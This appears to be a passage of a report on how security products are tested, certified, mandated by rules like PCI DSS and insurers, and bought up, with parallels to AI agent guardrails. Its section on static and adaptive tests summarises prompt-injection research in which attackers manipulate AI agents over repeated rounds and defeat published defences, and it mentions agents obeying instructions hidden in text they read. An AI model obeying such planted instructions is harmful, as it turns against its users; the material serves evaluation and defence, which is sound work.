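Bontchev called the WildList a "quality equalizer", because most products scored close to 100 percent on it. Passing such a test is weak evidence that a product is good. Suppose half of all products are good, and a test passes 99 percent of the good ones and 90 percent of the poor ones. If a product passes, the chance that it is good rises from 50 percent to only 52 percent. If it fails, the chance drops to 9 percent. An easy test is therefore useful mainly for identifying the products that fail, but ICSA kept those results private.

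ICSA had certified 42 firewalls by the end of January 2000. Makers of $100,000 firewalls later objected that their products had the same certificate as a $200 one, according to Tech Monitor, and ICSA split its certificate into three levels.

MITRE, a non-profit that does much of its work for the US government, tried to test security products without a simple pass mark. Since 2019 it has imitated the methods of particular hacking groups and recorded which steps each product detected. Vendors volunteer and pay to take part. MITRE names the group in advance and publishes detailed results, but it does not rank vendors, so they calculate their own scores. According to Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025), Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score after the 2023 round, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft also claimed 100 percent by counting differently.

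In 2024 MITRE made the test more realistic by adding harmless activity and counting alerts. Some vendors responded by setting their products to raise alerts on all kinds of noise, which no customer would want. Even so, about two thirds of the participants detected less than half of the attack steps. Many of the weaker ones did not take part in 2025, and the average detection rate rose from around 75 percent in 2022 to almost 100 percent in 2025.

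Products with perfect scores could still differ widely. CrowdStrike and Sophos both reported 100 percent detection in 2025. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* found that CrowdStrike raised only a handful of alerts in each scenario, while Sophos raised hundreds and also blocked harmless activity in a test for false positives. These differences were in the published data, but Forrester says many security staff struggle to interpret it.

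### Edelman's study of trust seals

If a certificate is easy to get, sellers with something to hide may want it most. An unknown site that plans to sell its visitors' email addresses may gain a lot from displaying a badge that would do little for a well-known shop.

In 2006 Benjamin Edelman, then a doctoral student at Harvard, tested whether websites with privacy seals were more trustworthy than others. He checked which of about half a million of the most visited websites had a seal from TRUSTe, which sold the seals and checked applicants only lightly. He then looked up the sites' ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that used software to download programs from websites and sign up for their mailing lists to see whether spyware or spam followed. By SiteAdvisor's data, 5.4 percent of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the others. Sites with a seal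 from BBBOnLine, which screened applicants more strictly, did slightly better than average.

The comparison is imperfect because TRUSTe certified privacy policies, and a site could follow its policy while sending a lot of spam. Fewer than a thousand sites had the seal, so the 5.4 percent is only about fifty bad sites. The study also shows only that worse sites were more likely to have the seal, not that the seal made any site worse.

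This effect was probably weaker for antivirus and firewall certificates, because good vendors wanted them too. The risk is greater in a young market such as AI agent security. If someone sells a guardrail badge that requires little more than a fee and a questionnaire, established vendors may ignore it, and unknown ones could use it to look respectable.

### Who may test a product

Participation in MITRE's test was voluntary, and it fell from 30 participants in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025 (Poireault, 2026, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*). Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all withdrew in 2025, saying they wanted their engineers to work on other things. In the same announcement, Palo Alto Networks mentioned its perfect results from the previous two rounds. A vendor with perfect results has little to gain from another round and could lose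 a record that helps it sell its product.

Vendors also had better reasons to leave. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, conceded in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) that his team may have made the test too hard that year. The team had also let its annual forum with vendors lapse. An engineering director at CrowdStrike, which still took part, said the tests had become "vendor theater", with companies spending heavily to gain publicity rather than improve security.

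A laboratory that buys products itself doesn't need vendors to volunteer them. NSS Labs tested security products in groups and sold the reports to subscribers, so at least some of its income came from buyers. CrowdStrike had hired NSS to test its Falcon software privately and was unhappy with the work. When NSS prepared to include Falcon in a public report, CrowdStrike asked a federal court to block the report. The judge refused, and NSS published it in February 2017, during the security industry's largest conference. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* describes how NSS continued testing Falcon with software from a reseller.

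On 18 September 2018 NSS filed an antitrust suit against CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), which vendors and testers had founded in 2008 to agree on how to run fair tests. AMTSO doesn't test products itself, and its vendor members outnumber the testers. Its members had voted for a nominally voluntary testing protocol. NSS alleged that the vendors were using the protocol to boycott laboratories that didn't follow it, and the defendants denied this.

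In 2019 NSS settled with CrowdStrike, retracted the Falcon results as incomplete and inaccurate, and apologised. That August a judge dismissed the antitrust claims, partly because NSS had not shown how the alleged boycott harmed the market as a whole, but let NSS file a new complaint. NSS did so in October and dropped the case on 3 December, the day before its next reply was due, according to Wilson Sonsini (2019), the law firm that represented Symantec. AMTSO then asked the court to make NSS pay AMTSO's legal fees.

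NSS closed in October 2020, a year after a private equity company took it over, and blamed the pandemic. Its founder, Vikram Phatak, relaunched it in July 2025 with its partners and executives as owners (Raynovich, 2025, *NSS Labs Is Back! And That's a Great Thing*).

No court decided whether there had been a boycott. CrowdStrike had good reason to complain about the Falcon test, and a careless laboratory can cost a vendor sales it deserved. But if vendors can shut out any laboratory whose methods they dislike, buyers will see results only from tests that vendors are willing to risk. Shutting out a laboratory is easier when the software depends on the vendor's own servers, as most AI guardrails sold as services do, because the vendor can close the tester's account.

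Some of the companies that left MITRE's test have joined another. Palo Alto Networks joined CrowdStrike, Sophos and others in PIVOT, a programme run by the British laboratory SE Labs, which expects to publish results in January 2027. Its testers follow each attack to the end and record how far the intruder got. Analysts from Gartner and Forrester will examine the evidence before publication. Vendors will also see their results early, which helps them fix faults, but the product on sale when the results are published may then differ somewhat from the one tested.

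### Static and adaptive tests of AI defences

A static test uses a list of attacks fixed in advance, as the WildList tests did. In an adaptive test, the attacker responds to the defence and keeps trying. A defence that does well only in static tests may offer little protection against a persistent attacker.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared static and adaptive tests of seven published defences against prompt injection. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the most effective attack on each defence succeeded on average 21.7 percent of the time in static tests and 41.8 percent in adaptive ones. Several defences with very low attack success rates in static tests did much worse in adaptive ones, with rates of up to 50 percent. On a second small model, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher in adaptive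 tests.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of adaptation. The static tests covered 420 cases, but the adaptive tests covered only 40 because repeated attacks are expensive to run. He and colleagues describe those 40 as a "vulnerable subset", which suggests that they were easier to attack from the start. A success rate of 50 percent on 40 cases is also compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 65 percent. The team also used the comparison to introduce its own defence, which did much better in the same tests.

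But other research points the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere defeated twelve published defences, most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

Researchers have also lacked a common way to compare defences. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight earlier benchmarks for prompt injection and found that all eight used static attacks and only three evaluated defences. It introduces a shared platform of the same name, on which anyone can combine a defence, an attack and a set of tasks. The platform records how often attacks succeed and how well the model still does the user's work. Many defences that did well on one kind of task did poorly on another. They had particular trouble when the planted text concerned the user's own question, since a false answer in a document can look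 just like an honest mistake.

PIArena is public, so vendors can train on its tasks, as antivirus companies did with the WildList. Memorising the tasks is less useful because PIArena's attack adapts to the defence, but a vendor could still tune its product against that particular attack.

Measured failure rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether AI attackers could manipulate AI agents in 21 scenarios. Between 0 and 1 percent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, depending on the model, and between 8.3 and 19 percent succeeded over 15 rounds. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a failure rate of 1 percent or less for a model that fails at least 8 percent of the time when attackers get 15 rounds.

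A single score can also mislead a buyer about which model is safer. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall failure rates, 8.3 and 11.1 percent. But in one scenario, attacks succeeded 60 percent of the time against Claude and 7 percent against GPT-5.4. Each scenario's sample was small, but the gap is too large to be chance. Rankings differed so much between scenarios that a company would learn more from a test resembling its own use of agents than from the overall scores.

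Test results also depend on the choice of attacker. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. To certify guardrails, a laboratory would have to state which attackers it used and how long they tried, and repeat the test as attackers improve.

### No independent comparison yet

As of early December 2026, no independent laboratory appears to have published a comparison of how well commercial agent security products stop attacks. Academic researchers mostly test defences that anyone can download. Geng and colleagues, for example, used only open-source versions.

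The relaunched NSS Labs plans to fill the gap. In March 2026 it announced a programme to test AI guardrails with hundreds of thousands of attack scenarios, but NSS Labs (2026) described the method as still "in development". According to the laboratory's website, the method covers prompt injection, evasion, the security of agents and their tools, and performance under stress. NSS does not seem to have published any results yet. The programme's lead partner is Keysight, which sells testing equipment. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that F5, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft supported an accompanying white paper. All three sell guardrails, so NSS will need to show that its supporters did not influence the results.

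For now, buyers have comparisons like *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, which set out to validate one product, DKnownAI Guard, against guardrails from Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera. DKnownAI Guard came first, detecting 96.5 percent of the harmful inputs, but it also wrongly flagged 9.6 percent of the harmless ones. At that rate, a company whose agents make 500,000 harmless tool calls a day would get about 48,000 false alarms daily. The test inputs may have been harder than everyday traffic, in which case the actual number would be lower.

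### Assessors inside the laboratories

The companies that build AI models have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six employees of METR would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do without human help. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

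In mid-November OpenAI described similar agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are METR again; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop methods for examining how models work. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

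| Assessor | Who decides what to test | What the public learns | What the company under test can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICSA, firewalls | Vendor applies and pays | Passes, and any decertification | Keep failed attempts private |
| VB100 | Vendor submits a product | Passes and failures | Stay out |
| MITRE | Vendor volunteers and pays | Detailed results, no ranking | Stay out |
| NSS Labs, 2017 | Laboratory chooses | Subscribers get named results | Withhold the product or sue |
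| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invites METR | METR's reports | Require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Both sides agree a scope | Assessors' reports | Redact secrets, request delays |

On paper, METR can publish negative findings about Anthropic more freely than ICSA could about a firewall vendor. OpenAI's terms are a little weaker because they allow a delay, which can matter a great deal when a model may be out of date within months. Neither arrangement lets assessors choose a product and test it without permission, as NSS could. The assessors also lack the legal authority of bank examiners, and a laboratory that invited them may be able to stop inviting them.

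The assessors' great advantage is that they can ask the engineers why they think their safeguards work, as Ranum wanted in the 1990s. They can also examine internal records and models not yet on sale. But they assess the laboratories' models and safety practices, so their findings do little to help a company choose among 239 security products. Expert testers may also be scarce again, since METR is already working inside both companies.

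## How rules, audits and insurance make a product compulsory

A company that can't tell which security products work may still have to buy one because its bank, its customers or its insurer insists. This usually starts when an organisation with power over the company writes a rule that requires a certain kind of product. Auditors then ask to see it, so the company looks for a product they will recognise. Insurers may also ask about it on their application forms, and raise the price or refuse cover if the company doesn't have it. By then a security manager can justify the budget by showing that the company would fail its audit without the product, rather than by arguing that it stops attacks.

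### The payment-card standard

The clearest example is PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards. Its first version, Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2004), applied to every bank, shop and service company that stored, processed or transmitted card data. Under several of its twelve requirements, companies had to use specific types of product: a firewall with stateful inspection, antivirus software on all desktops and email systems, and intrusion detection or prevention systems. Eighteen months earlier, Gartner had told its customers to stop investing in intrusion detection. Visa also named a brand, Tripwire, as an example of software that protects logs against tampering.

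The card brands could enforce these requirements because merchants depended on the brands. A merchant accepts cards through a bank, which has a contract with the card brand. In late 2006 Visa announced fines for banks of up to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that failed to prove compliance by the following autumn. A bank could pass the fine on to the merchant or stop processing its card payments. Companies also had to require, by contract, that any outside firm with access to their card data follow the standard, so it applied even to firms that had never dealt with a card brand.

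An assessor visited large merchants every year, and smaller merchants filled in a form. Visa's *Payment Card Industry Self-Assessment Questionnaire* (2004) included a yes-or-no question about whether each mobile computer with a direct internet connection had a personal firewall and antivirus software. It was much easier for a shop owner with three laptops to buy the software than to justify answering "no".

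Companies had to review the logs of all the systems covered by the standard at least once a day, back them up to a central server or to media that were hard to alter, and usually keep them for at least a year. If a retail chain had 200 servers that each wrote 5,000 log entries a day, someone who spent one second on each entry would need 278 hours to read one day's logs. Visa did not mention SIEM, which did not yet have that name, but a SIEM could do most of this work and print a report for the assessor.

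Sales figures fit this account but don't prove it. Gartner reported that the SIEM market grew by 15 percent in 2010, from $858 million to $987 million, and that the most common type of project was funded for both threat monitoring and compliance reports. Other rules, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law on company accounts, also increased demand for log records. Alert overload had created a market for these products before any of these rules. So PCI DSS probably brought many purchases forward, but nobody can say how much of the $987 million it accounted for.

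### What the rule improved and what it wasted

The breach at the retailer TJX illustrates what a compulsory minimum could prevent. In 2005, intruders reportedly entered a wireless network that relied on WEP, an old form of encryption that was easy to break. They reportedly also found magnetic-stripe data that TJX should have deleted. The 2004 standard already forbade companies to rely on WEP alone or to keep the full stripe data after a payment was authorised. Banks that sued TJX alleged that it had failed nine of the twelve requirements. However, a shop could obey the rules on WEP and stripe data without buying a security product, so the case is weaker support for the requirements that did name products.

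Verizon, which investigates breaches and sells compliance assessments, reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies it had investigated over ten years had been fully compliant at the time. This is weaker evidence for compliance than it seems, because Verizon also found that fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing an assessment. Most breached companies would therefore have been out of compliance even if compliance did nothing to prevent breaches.

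Target passed its PCI assessment in September 2013, about two months before its breach. It had the required kinds of product, but its staff did not act on the warnings in time, and an assessor who visits once a year can hardly check how staff will respond to warnings. Kliarsky's *Methodology for Firewall Reviews for PCI Compliance* proposed a way to keep firewalls compliant all the time instead of only "when the PCI assessor is coming", which suggests that preparing for the visit was a familiar habit.

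Audits also affect how companies divide their security budgets. Forrester's 2010 research for Microsoft and RSA found that companies spent about as much of those budgets on compliance as on protecting their own secrets, although they valued the secrets considerably more than the customer data that compliance rules covered. RSA had an interest in this result because it sold products for protecting secrets, and the companies' valuations were rough guesses. But the pattern is plausible, since a card brand can fine a shop's bank when the shop loses card numbers and has no reason to do so when the shop loses its own secrets, such as expansion plans.

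A rule can also favour a purchase over a better repair. From 2006, PCI DSS let companies choose between having specialists review the code of their public web applications for flaws and installing a web application firewall, which filters requests to a website. A review may find flaws that programmers then have to fix, and it needs repeating when the code changes. A firewall leaves the flaws in place but is easier to buy and to show to an assessor. If a future rule let companies choose between redesigning an AI agent's permissions and installing a guardrail, many would probably install the guardrail.

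Some requirements outlasted the reasons for them. The 2004 version of PCI DSS made staff change their passwords every 90 days. NIST advised against routine password changes in 2017, because people tend to respond with weaker passwords, but the 2022 version of PCI DSS still allowed the 90-day change as one way to protect accounts secured only by a password. The standard also kept the word "anti-virus" until its previous version expired in 2024, ten years after a Symantec executive called antivirus dead. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, notes that the term then became "anti-malware". Companies still have to re-examine periodically even the machines they consider safe from malware, and HALOCK (2023), a security consultancy, lists a new requirement to analyse how often they should do so.

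The rule did not guarantee sales for specialist vendors, though, because a company could meet the requirement with the antivirus software that Windows had included since 2012. The demand a rule creates may go to whoever can meet it most cheaply.

### From product names to broader terms

In version 4.0 of PCI DSS, published in 2022, the first requirement became "Install and maintain network security controls". *PCI DSS v4.0 Highlights*, Holloway's presentation for the council that maintains the standard, lists greater flexibility among the aims. A company that runs everything in the cloud may control traffic through its provider's settings instead of a traditional firewall. Version 4.0 also lets companies meet the stated purpose of most requirements in their own way if they can show an assessor that their method works.

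This makes room for new products, but an assessor now has to judge whether an unfamiliar control works, which is much harder than confirming that a firewall exists. Small companies with little expertise may prefer the old checklist.

A rule can create demand for a product without naming it. Version 4.0 of PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires companies to use automated mechanisms to review their logs, a rule that became binding in March 2025. It doesn't require a SIEM (a system that collects and analyzes security logs), but a large company would struggle to comply without one or something very similar.

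### Standards that connect products

PCI DSS is a standard for organisations, and certification rules of this kind add buyers to the market. Technical standards such as log formats let products from different vendors work together. This makes it easier for existing buyers to switch vendors, so large vendors have less reason to support a shared format.

The older markets got much more of the first kind than the second.

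| Market | Shared technical standards | Treatment in PCI DSS, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Common network protocols, but each vendor kept its own rule language | Required by name |
| Antivirus | Signature formats stayed private; YARA, an open format for describing malware, came later and mainly served analysts | Required by name |
| SIEM | Syslog for sending logs; Sigma for detection rules, 2017; Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework for log fields, 2022 | Daily log review required |
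| DLP | A common protocol for passing web traffic to a scanner, but no common policy format | Not mentioned, though the standard restricted the storage of card data |
| CASB | None of importance; each cloud provider had its own interface | Did not exist |

SIEM customers would have gained most from a shared log format, because so much of the work was translating logs. MITRE tried to create one, but stopped when the US government cut its funding. Amazon, Splunk and others launched the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework in 2022, more than twenty years after the first SIEM products. Sigma, a shared format for detection rules, spread sooner because it required little cooperation from vendors. An analyst writes a rule once, and free software converts it into the search language of each SIEM.

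AI agents got a technical standard much earlier. In November 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, and its main rivals soon adopted it. A gateway can inspect MCP traffic without a separate connection for each tool, which makes gateways easier to build and replace.

MCP's specification also contains security rules that name specific controls. In the 2025 versions, for example, the server that provides a tool must refuse a login token issued for another service, and a person should always be able to reject a tool call. But support for logins was optional, and the specification stated that the protocol could not enforce its own security principles. A developer who ignores these rules can still connect an agent, and no auditor checks for compliance.

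### Lists, laws and certificates for AI agents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list names risks, such as an attacker redirecting an agent's goal, and suggests controls against them. Following it is voluntary, but another document could make it compulsory. The 2004 card standard required web developers to work from secure coding guidelines such as OWASP's and referred them to its list of web weaknesses, so assessors could ask about advice that had been voluntary.

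Vendors help to write the list. One of the teams leading it belongs to Zenity, an AI agent security company that F5 has agreed to buy (Otto, 2026, *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*). Vendors' researchers study real attacks and can spend working hours on an unpaid project, which few other people can do. They also gain if the list emphasises risks that their employer's product addresses. The list covers only ten broad risks, so there is limited room for such bias. The bias would matter more if someone turned the list into a detailed checklist of controls.

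NIST mostly specifies controls and processes that companies can choose whether to adopt. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that NIST's framework for managing AI risks offers no direct route to certification. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting its main catalogue of security controls to single AI agents and to groups of agents, and in February 2026 it started an initiative on agent standards. Federal agencies have to use the catalogue, so this work could eventually become compulsory for them and some of their suppliers.

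Companies can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. It sets out processes for managing AI, such as assessing risks and assigning responsibility. Zeltser notes that it covers the management system, not the agent's behaviour. A company could therefore hold the certificate even if its agent obeys hidden instructions in the text it reads.

The EU AI Act is the only one of these with the force of law across a large market. It mostly requires outcomes. For instance, a high-risk system must resist outsiders' attempts to alter its behaviour, but the company can choose how. The Act is more specific about records. It requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, which could help to sell runtime monitoring.

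But most agents may fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications and credit scoring. The rules would cover an agent that screens CVs, but normally not one that answers email or repairs code.

An amendment also delayed the rules for these uses by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. High-risk AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws has until 2 August 2028 to comply.

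Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official European standard can presume it meets the matching part of the law, just as a shop with the right firewall could expect to satisfy its assessor. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. Until they publish the others, a vendor can't credibly say buying its product will satisfy the law.

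### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents from a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, describes its 51 requirements, including controls such as human oversight and running code in an isolated environment. Outside testers attack the agent every quarter. In August 2026, Lovable, whose agent writes software for people who often can't program, became the first company of its kind to earn the certificate. Lovable hoped the certificate would reassure the procurement teams that decide whether a large company may use its product.

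Stan wrote that customers of a certified agent have insurance through Lloyd's of London, so someone loses money if the controls fail. *New Framework Support* (2026), from the compliance software seller Drata, says only that companies can pair the certificate with insurance, so a buyer should ask to see the policy.

AIUC writes the requirements, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, approves the auditors and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of the risk AIUC keeps itself and how much other insurers at Lloyd's carry.

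The company seeking the certificate chooses its own auditor and which agent to submit. It might get a version certified that only answers questions, then sell one that can also issue refunds. Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data the audit covered.

Even so, AIUC-1 has attracted the kind of businesses that grew up around PCI DSS. Sensiba, an accounting firm, lists six firms that offer the audit, including itself, BDO and Grant Thornton. The British standards company BSI also offers it, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The Cloud Security Alliance lets certified companies display the mark in its public registry. According to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium behind AIUC-1, other members include JP Morgan and Salesforce. All these firms now have some reason to want more customers to ask for the certificate.

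### Insurers' terms

Insurers have made security controls nearly compulsory before. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many asked whether applicants used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel an electronics manufacturer's policy. The manufacturer had said it used multi-factor authentication, but after a ransomware attack Travelers found that the company used it only to protect its firewall. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation.

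Insurers have mostly begun with exclusions for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, released generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports 2,369 records of such exclusions across 49 states by the middle of the year. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP plans to supply insurers with evidence about AI risks, cautioned that an insurer may file an exclusion without applying it.

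An exclusion gives companies little reason to buy security software, because it removes a cause of loss from the policy whatever controls the company has. A company can install multi-factor authentication to get cover, but installing a guardrail won't restore cover for an excluded loss. For that, it has to buy separate AI insurance, which Kenneally says is usually narrow, with rather low limits. Some of these newer policies depend on technical evaluation or certification, and they could come to require particular controls.

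Insurers may not yet know what to require. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and judged that standard security controls would not have prevented or reduced the harm in 329 of them. Her company would benefit if insurers agreed, and many of the incidents did not involve attacks on agents. For example, fact-checking would do more than a firewall to keep a lawyer from submitting invented citations.

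It is also unclear which insurance policy should pay for an AI-related loss. Hinton's *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (2026) covers a report in which the insurer AXA XL described a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a faulty output that harms someone else and an outage at an AI provider. Each would involve different policies, but AXA XL did not say which. An insurer that can't tell which of its policies covers a loss isn't ready to add a standard question about agents to every application form.

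### Which could become the next PCI DSS

| Document or practice | What it names | Who can insist on it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Risks, with suggested controls | Nobody, unless a contract refers to it |
| NIST's work on agents | Controls and processes | Nobody yet; possibly federal agencies later |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management processes | Customers |
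| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Mostly outcomes, plus logging | Regulators, from December 2027 |
| MCP security rules | Controls | Nobody systematically |
| AIUC-1 | Controls and regular tests | Customers and some insurers |
| Insurers' exclusions | A type of loss | Insurers, but without a control to adopt |

AIUC-1, or a rival built the same way, is the most likely to fill the role of PCI DSS. Its requirements are specific enough for an auditor to check, it covers agents themselves, and a growing number of firms earn money from it. But it has no enforcer like Visa, which could cut a shop off from card payments. A company that ignores AIUC-1 loses only the customers who ask for it. In the near future it will probably work more like SOC 2, an auditor's report on a service provider's controls that large customers often demand before signing a contract.

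AIUC is seeking stronger backing. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, it recommended documented assurance for important or high-risk uses of AI, but said the requirements need not prescribe a particular certification. A general requirement would still send customers to AIUC, as the card standard sent customers to SIEM vendors without mentioning their product.

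Banks and card brands could enforce a certification requirement for AI agents. *When An AI Agent Calls Your Insurer, Who Sent It?* (Hinton, 2026) cites an American Banker report that at least five large US banks block outside AI agents from customer accounts. Agent makers want that access, so the banks have leverage over them, as Visa had over shops. If customers press for access, the banks could admit agents that hold a certificate and keep blocking the rest. None of the five appears to have announced such a rule.

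Some AI agents already fall under PCI DSS. The 2004 version covered any application in or connected to the systems that hold card data, and an agent that takes card payments fits that description. An assessor can therefore ask what data the agent may read and who reviews its logs. These questions would help sell permission controls and monitoring sooner than guardrails, because no PCI DSS requirement mentions prompt injection.

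## How vendors are bought up and products become features

A bank that must show an assessor how it monitors its AI agents will probably ask its existing security suppliers before looking for a new one. A supplier without a suitable product can build one or buy a company that has one, and buying is usually faster. Larger companies bought most of the specialists in the older security markets for this reason. Others lost customers because a platform owner, such as Microsoft, built similar protection into its own system.

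### Why specialists sell

On top of the product's price, each additional vendor creates work for the customer, who has to check the vendor's own security, negotiate a contract, connect the product to the SIEM and teach staff to use another console. A company with dozens of security products may therefore accept a slightly worse one from a supplier it already uses.

CrowdStrike, which sells software that detects attacks on computers, has agreed to buy Zscaler, whose software controls what people and programs can reach over a network. CrowdStrike plans to sell both companies' products under a single contract (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*). About 8,000 Zscaler customers don't yet buy anything from CrowdStrike.

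Bundles can also bring in more money than separate sales, because an extra copy of a program costs the vendor almost nothing. Suppose one customer would pay 100 for a firewall and 20 for a guardrail, and another would pay 60 for each. If the vendor sells them separately, its best price is 60 for each product. Both customers buy the firewall, one buys the guardrail, and the vendor earns 180. If it sells only a bundle for 120, both customers buy it and the vendor earns 240.

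Bundling is bad for a company that sells only guardrails. Once customers own a bundle that includes a guardrail, they will pay a specialist only for what its product does better. A specialist with a better product may be unable to prove it, since buyers have no good way to compare guardrails.

Many specialists also depend on another company's system to enforce their controls. Zenity's software learns what each of a customer's agents is supposed to do and sets limits on it, but can enforce those limits only as far as the platform running the agent allows. F5's systems carry traffic to and from applications, so they can block a request on the way, but they have no information about what the agent is meant to do. Otto reports that F5 wants to combine the two, so that an agent could still read a calendar invitation while F5's software blocked an instruction hidden in it. DLP vendors had the same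 difficulty on users' machines. Websense, which sold web filters, already had software on those machines when it bought the DLP vendor PortAuthority.

In 2007, Symantec's chief executive said the company bought others when its own development might be too slow to catch an opportunity, or when it could buy a market leader and make it much bigger, according to ABC News' *Symantec CEO Expects More Acquisitions*. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* suggests a less flattering motive for the recent AI deals: large vendors didn't want to be the only ones without an AI security product. Grigg's banks bought security products for much the same reason.

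### DLP prices rise and collapse

The takeovers of data loss prevention (DLP) vendors are the best documented, and they show how quickly prices can fall once the main buyers have what they need. Daly and Coplan, in *DLP deal flow*, counted about thirteen deals in three years, worth $850 million in total. Symantec's purchase of Vontu made up two fifths of that value.

| Announced | Buyer | Target | Price, $ million | Price as a multiple of yearly sales |
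|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | McAfee | Onigma | 20 | Unknown |
| December 2006 | Websense | PortAuthority | 80–90 | Unknown |
| August 2007 | EMC | Tablus | About 50 | 8 |
| September 2007 | Raytheon | Oakley Networks | 193 | 6 |
| October 2007 | Trend Micro | Provilla | About 15 | Unknown |
| November 2007 | Symantec | Vontu | 350 | 12 |
| July 2008 | McAfee | Reconnex | 46 | Unknown |
| January 2009 | CA | Orchestria | About 30 | 1.4 |
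| September 2009 | Trustwave | Vericept | About 20 | 2 |

Some of the prices and sales figures are estimates. For example, Rich Mogull's *DLP Acquisitions* (2007) puts the price of PortAuthority at $80 million, while eWeek's *Symantec Completes $350M Acquisition of Vontu* puts it at $90 million. But such errors are too small to explain the fall in prices from about ten times sales to one or two times sales.

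Mogull expected sales in the whole DLP market, including products that only had some DLP features, to total no more than $180 million in 2007. Symantec paid nearly twice that for one vendor, a price it could justify only if DLP grew quickly or helped sell its other products. By 2009 most of the obvious acquirers already owned a DLP product, and the financial crisis had lowered acquisition prices in general. Even Vericept, a pioneer of DLP, sold for only about $20 million.

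Mogull predicted that successful buyers would use DLP as the foundation of a wider data protection platform, and that those who bought it just to add a feature would lose. He disapproved of Trend Micro's purchase because Provilla covered only users' machines. He was also unimpressed by McAfee's first purchase, which could protect card numbers but not search storage. Nine months later McAfee bought Reconnex, which eWeek's *McAfee Buys Out Data Loss Prevention Specialist Reconnex* (2008) described as a way to round out McAfee's data protection.

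An acquirer's existing customers did not necessarily buy the product it had acquired. Websense knew the people who bought web filters, but Rich Mogull noted that data loss prevention (DLP) involved a different part of the customer's organisation and a different way of thinking about security. Nearly a year after the acquisition, he thought Websense was still struggling to sell DLP.

### SIEM and cloud brokers

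SIEM went through two rounds of takeovers. In 2006 the storage company EMC bought Network Intelligence for about $175 million. In 2010 Hewlett-Packard paid $1.5 billion for ArcSight, roughly eight times ArcSight's yearly sales. On 4 October 2011, IBM announced that it would buy Q1 Labs, and McAfee announced that it would buy NitroSecurity.

The second round came in 2024. Cisco (2024) completed its $28 billion purchase of Splunk in March. In May, Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy the cloud version of QRadar, the product IBM had acquired with Q1 Labs. On the same day, two other SIEM vendors, Exabeam and LogRhythm, announced their merger.

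Splunk's $28 billion price suggests that not every security product shrinks into a minor feature. A SIEM holds the records that other products need, so a platform can be built around it. But the price also reflected Splunk's roughly two decades as an independent company and the many uses of its log search outside security.

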